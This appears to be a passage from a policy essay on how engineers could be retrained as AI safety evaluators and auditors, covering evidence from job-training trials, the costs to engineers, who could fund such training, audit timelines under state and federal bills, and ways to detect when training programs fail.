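These programs have the same selection problem as the British sandbox, because the workers who enroll may be those most likely to find a job anyway. In 2023, 70% of participants in the main federal programs had jobs two and four quarters after leaving them, but without a control group, the figure is weak evidence of what the training achieved.

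Randomized trials avoid this problem. One, which ran from 1987 to 1992, tested programs for disadvantaged people under the Job Training Partnership Act. Jacobs reports that participants saw no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and that any gains mostly faded. According to other accounts of the trial, the programs produced modest gains for adults but none for young people.

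Researchers later tested the programs that replaced it under the Workforce Investment Act. They randomly offered people basic help, basic help plus one-to-one counseling, or both plus funds for training. Counseling improved employment and earnings, but the offer of training added nothing in the first 30 months.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lose jobs to foreign competition, looks worse still in one study but effective in another. The first, a national study, matched participants with similar workers outside the program. Participants were less likely to have a job in the first couple of years, probably because they were in class, and after four years they still earned slightly less. But matching can't account for everything that makes people enroll. In the other study, the economist Benjamin Hyman used the fact that some government investigators approve more applications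 than others, so luck partly decided who got help. He estimated that workers who got it earned about $50,000 more over ten years.

Training aimed at a particular industry has done much better. In 2022, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that the programs raised earnings by roughly 12% to 34%. The programs screened applicants, trained them for jobs that local employers wanted to fill and helped with problems such as childcare. One of them, Per Scholas in New York, taught computer support, and its participants earned about a quarter more than the control group in the second year. Jacobs calls the evidence on these programs overwhelmingly positive but doubts that it generalizes, since the programs may change who gets good jobs without creating more of them.

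Retraining programs are hard to expand. Lee, Soroushian and colleagues note in their 2025 white paper, *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, that the best ones need expensive support services.

More recent evidence is somewhat encouraging. The Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025) describes a working paper that found benefits for displaced workers after job training, even in occupations at risk of automation.

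### Why engineers may be different

The people in these studies had little in common with frontier engineers. Most participants in American public training have low incomes, and some are homeless or have a criminal record. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that about 70% of the workers most exposed to AI hold jobs whose workers can generally manage a change of work. The 6.1 million who can't are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, and lack savings, local opportunities or widely useful skills, all of which an engineer who trains frontier models usually has.

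An engineer who becomes an evaluator also needs much less retraining than a factory worker who becomes a nurse and has to start again. The engineer keeps most of the skills in the first table.

But the engineer gives up more income while training. Someone on $400,000 a year would lose about $92,000 in salary during a 12-week fellowship that pays $15,000. Unlike the low-paid workers in the industry trials, the engineer may also earn less afterward. If an engineer earning $600,000 in salary and shares becomes an evaluator on $400,000, a standard study would record a 33% loss of earnings, even if the training had worked perfectly. The number of competent evaluators the training produces would be a better measure.

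Selection also makes the effect of safety fellowships hard to measure, since many of the people MATS accepts would probably have found safety work without it. MATS could measure its effect by holding a lottery among the applicants closest to the cutoff. Suppose 100 applicants are nearly tied for the last 50 places, and MATS draws names. If 40 of the 50 winners and 30 of the 50 losers have safety jobs two years later, the program accounts for about 10 of the winners' 40 jobs.

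### Who could pay

Developers can most easily afford to fund retraining. Training 100 people a year at $150,000 each, including part of their lost salary, would cost $15 million, or $2.5 million each if six developers split it. A developer acting alone has little reason to spend this, because a newly trained evaluator may leave for a rival or for METR. Charging every covered developer a fee would solve that problem, and a regulator or an independent body could choose the trainees and courses.

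According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let developers pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Letting developers pay directly for training is riskier than letting them pay for a single audit, because a company that chose which skills to teach could leave out those most likely to lead to embarrassing findings.

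Governments already fund retraining, but not for technical workers moving into safety work. Lee and colleagues recommend extending Pell Grants, the federal grants for low-income students, to more short courses. They also suggest loans or income-share agreements, under which graduates repay according to their earnings. These would work badly for safety work because they would give graduates a reason to take the best-paid job, which is often in capabilities. A government could instead cancel a quarter of a graduate's debt for each year they worked as an evaluator or inspector. Brookings lists a "right to retraining" among emerging state policies on AI, but this would do more to help displaced workers in general than to train evaluators.

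Philanthropies can act fastest, and MATS itself is a charity, but everyone who judges the developers could end up coming from one social network. Bak-Coleman points out that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, and that the same people appear on their boards. A public body spending fees from developers would bring in people whom those donors don't know.

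Funding jobs may matter more than funding courses. In *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published outside audits over a decade of AI systems deployed in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, although governments there had hundreds of documented algorithms. Magaard blames a lack of funding more than a lack of skill, and argues that "capacity follows funded demand". That argument applies only partly to frontier AI, where evaluators already offer very high salaries and still can't find enough people. A law that guarantees years of paid work would persuade more people to train, but it wouldn't replace the training itself.

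### Having inspectors ready when a law starts

Legislators often write a duty into law and assume that someone will be able to check compliance. Khan makes this criticism of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, whose most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Khan argues that the plan's list of obligations is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. For training, the sequence would be to agree on what a competent evaluation involves, teach people to do it, let them practice on real models, and only then make evaluations compulsory.

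Illinois starts its audits in January 2028, so a compliance auditor who needs three months of retraining could begin as late as October 2027, while a software developer who needs a year would have to begin next month. The schedule is therefore reasonable for training auditors to check whether companies keep their promises, but the state would already be behind if it had required auditors to judge the safety tests themselves.

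The federal bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer is now called the SAFE AI Act and has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Under the bill, the government would do some of the checking until outside verifiers are ready. The three representatives published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy says in the announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work.

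Working as a temporary government inspector could serve as training for safety work. If 30 people spent two years inspecting developers for a federal agency and then moved to outside organizations, the agency would have trained much of the new profession. But it would also lose its experienced staff just as it began supervising those organizations, so it would need to keep some of the inspectors.

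The Defense Department is phasing in outside certification of contractors that handle sensitive information. Its 2025 rule let most of them assess themselves in the first year, before outside certification began to spread in the second. An AI law could similarly start with companies' own tests, then have outsiders repeat a sample of them, and finally require full outside evaluations.

A law could tie the last step to capacity instead of a date, for example by starting it once three organizations each had ten qualified evaluators. But a developer that disliked evaluations could then delay them by hiring the evaluators. A final deadline would remove the incentive to do this.

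### Signs that training is failing

A retraining program can certify many people and still produce few working evaluators. To check for this, a funder should ask every graduate what job they have after six months and again after two years, and include those who don't reply in the total. Suppose 120 people graduate, 40 answer a survey and 36 of them have safety jobs. The program can advertise a 90% success rate, although the true figure could be as low as 30%. If most graduates are looking for work while evaluator jobs are unfilled, the course is probably teaching the wrong things. If they are looking for work and there are no vacancies, the law hasn't created the expected demand.

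Graduates may also end up in capabilities work, since a capabilities team would pay for skills such as drawing hidden abilities out of a model. A 2024 survey by MATS lists an alumnus on Anthropic's pretraining team and another who worked on "alignment and pretraining" there. Two people are too few to condemn a program, and the second job is hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. A funder could ask each graduate what share of their time goes to safety work, and treat a fall in the average from one cohort to the next as a warning sign. A cap on research compute would probably reduce the problem by making capabilities jobs scarcer and less well paid.

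Skills can also go out of date before workers get much use from them. Oschinski, Crawford and Wu (2024), in *AI and the Future of Workforce Training*, cite claims that technical skills now last less than five years on average, and only two and a half in some fields. If a skill lasts two and a half years, a student who learns it at the start of a year-long course has 18 months to use it after finishing. Skills in AI safety may go out of date even faster. According to Hall and Thompson, METR relied on AI to read the evidence from the Hugging Face attack, a task investigators would once have had to learn to do by hand.

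People still had to decide whether to believe what the AI reported, so a course should spend more time on that skill than on any particular tool. Teachers could plant 20 errors in an AI-written investigation and see how many the trainees catch. If a second AI model catches 15 on its own and the trainees also catch 15 when working with it, they haven't yet learned anything an employer needs to pay for.
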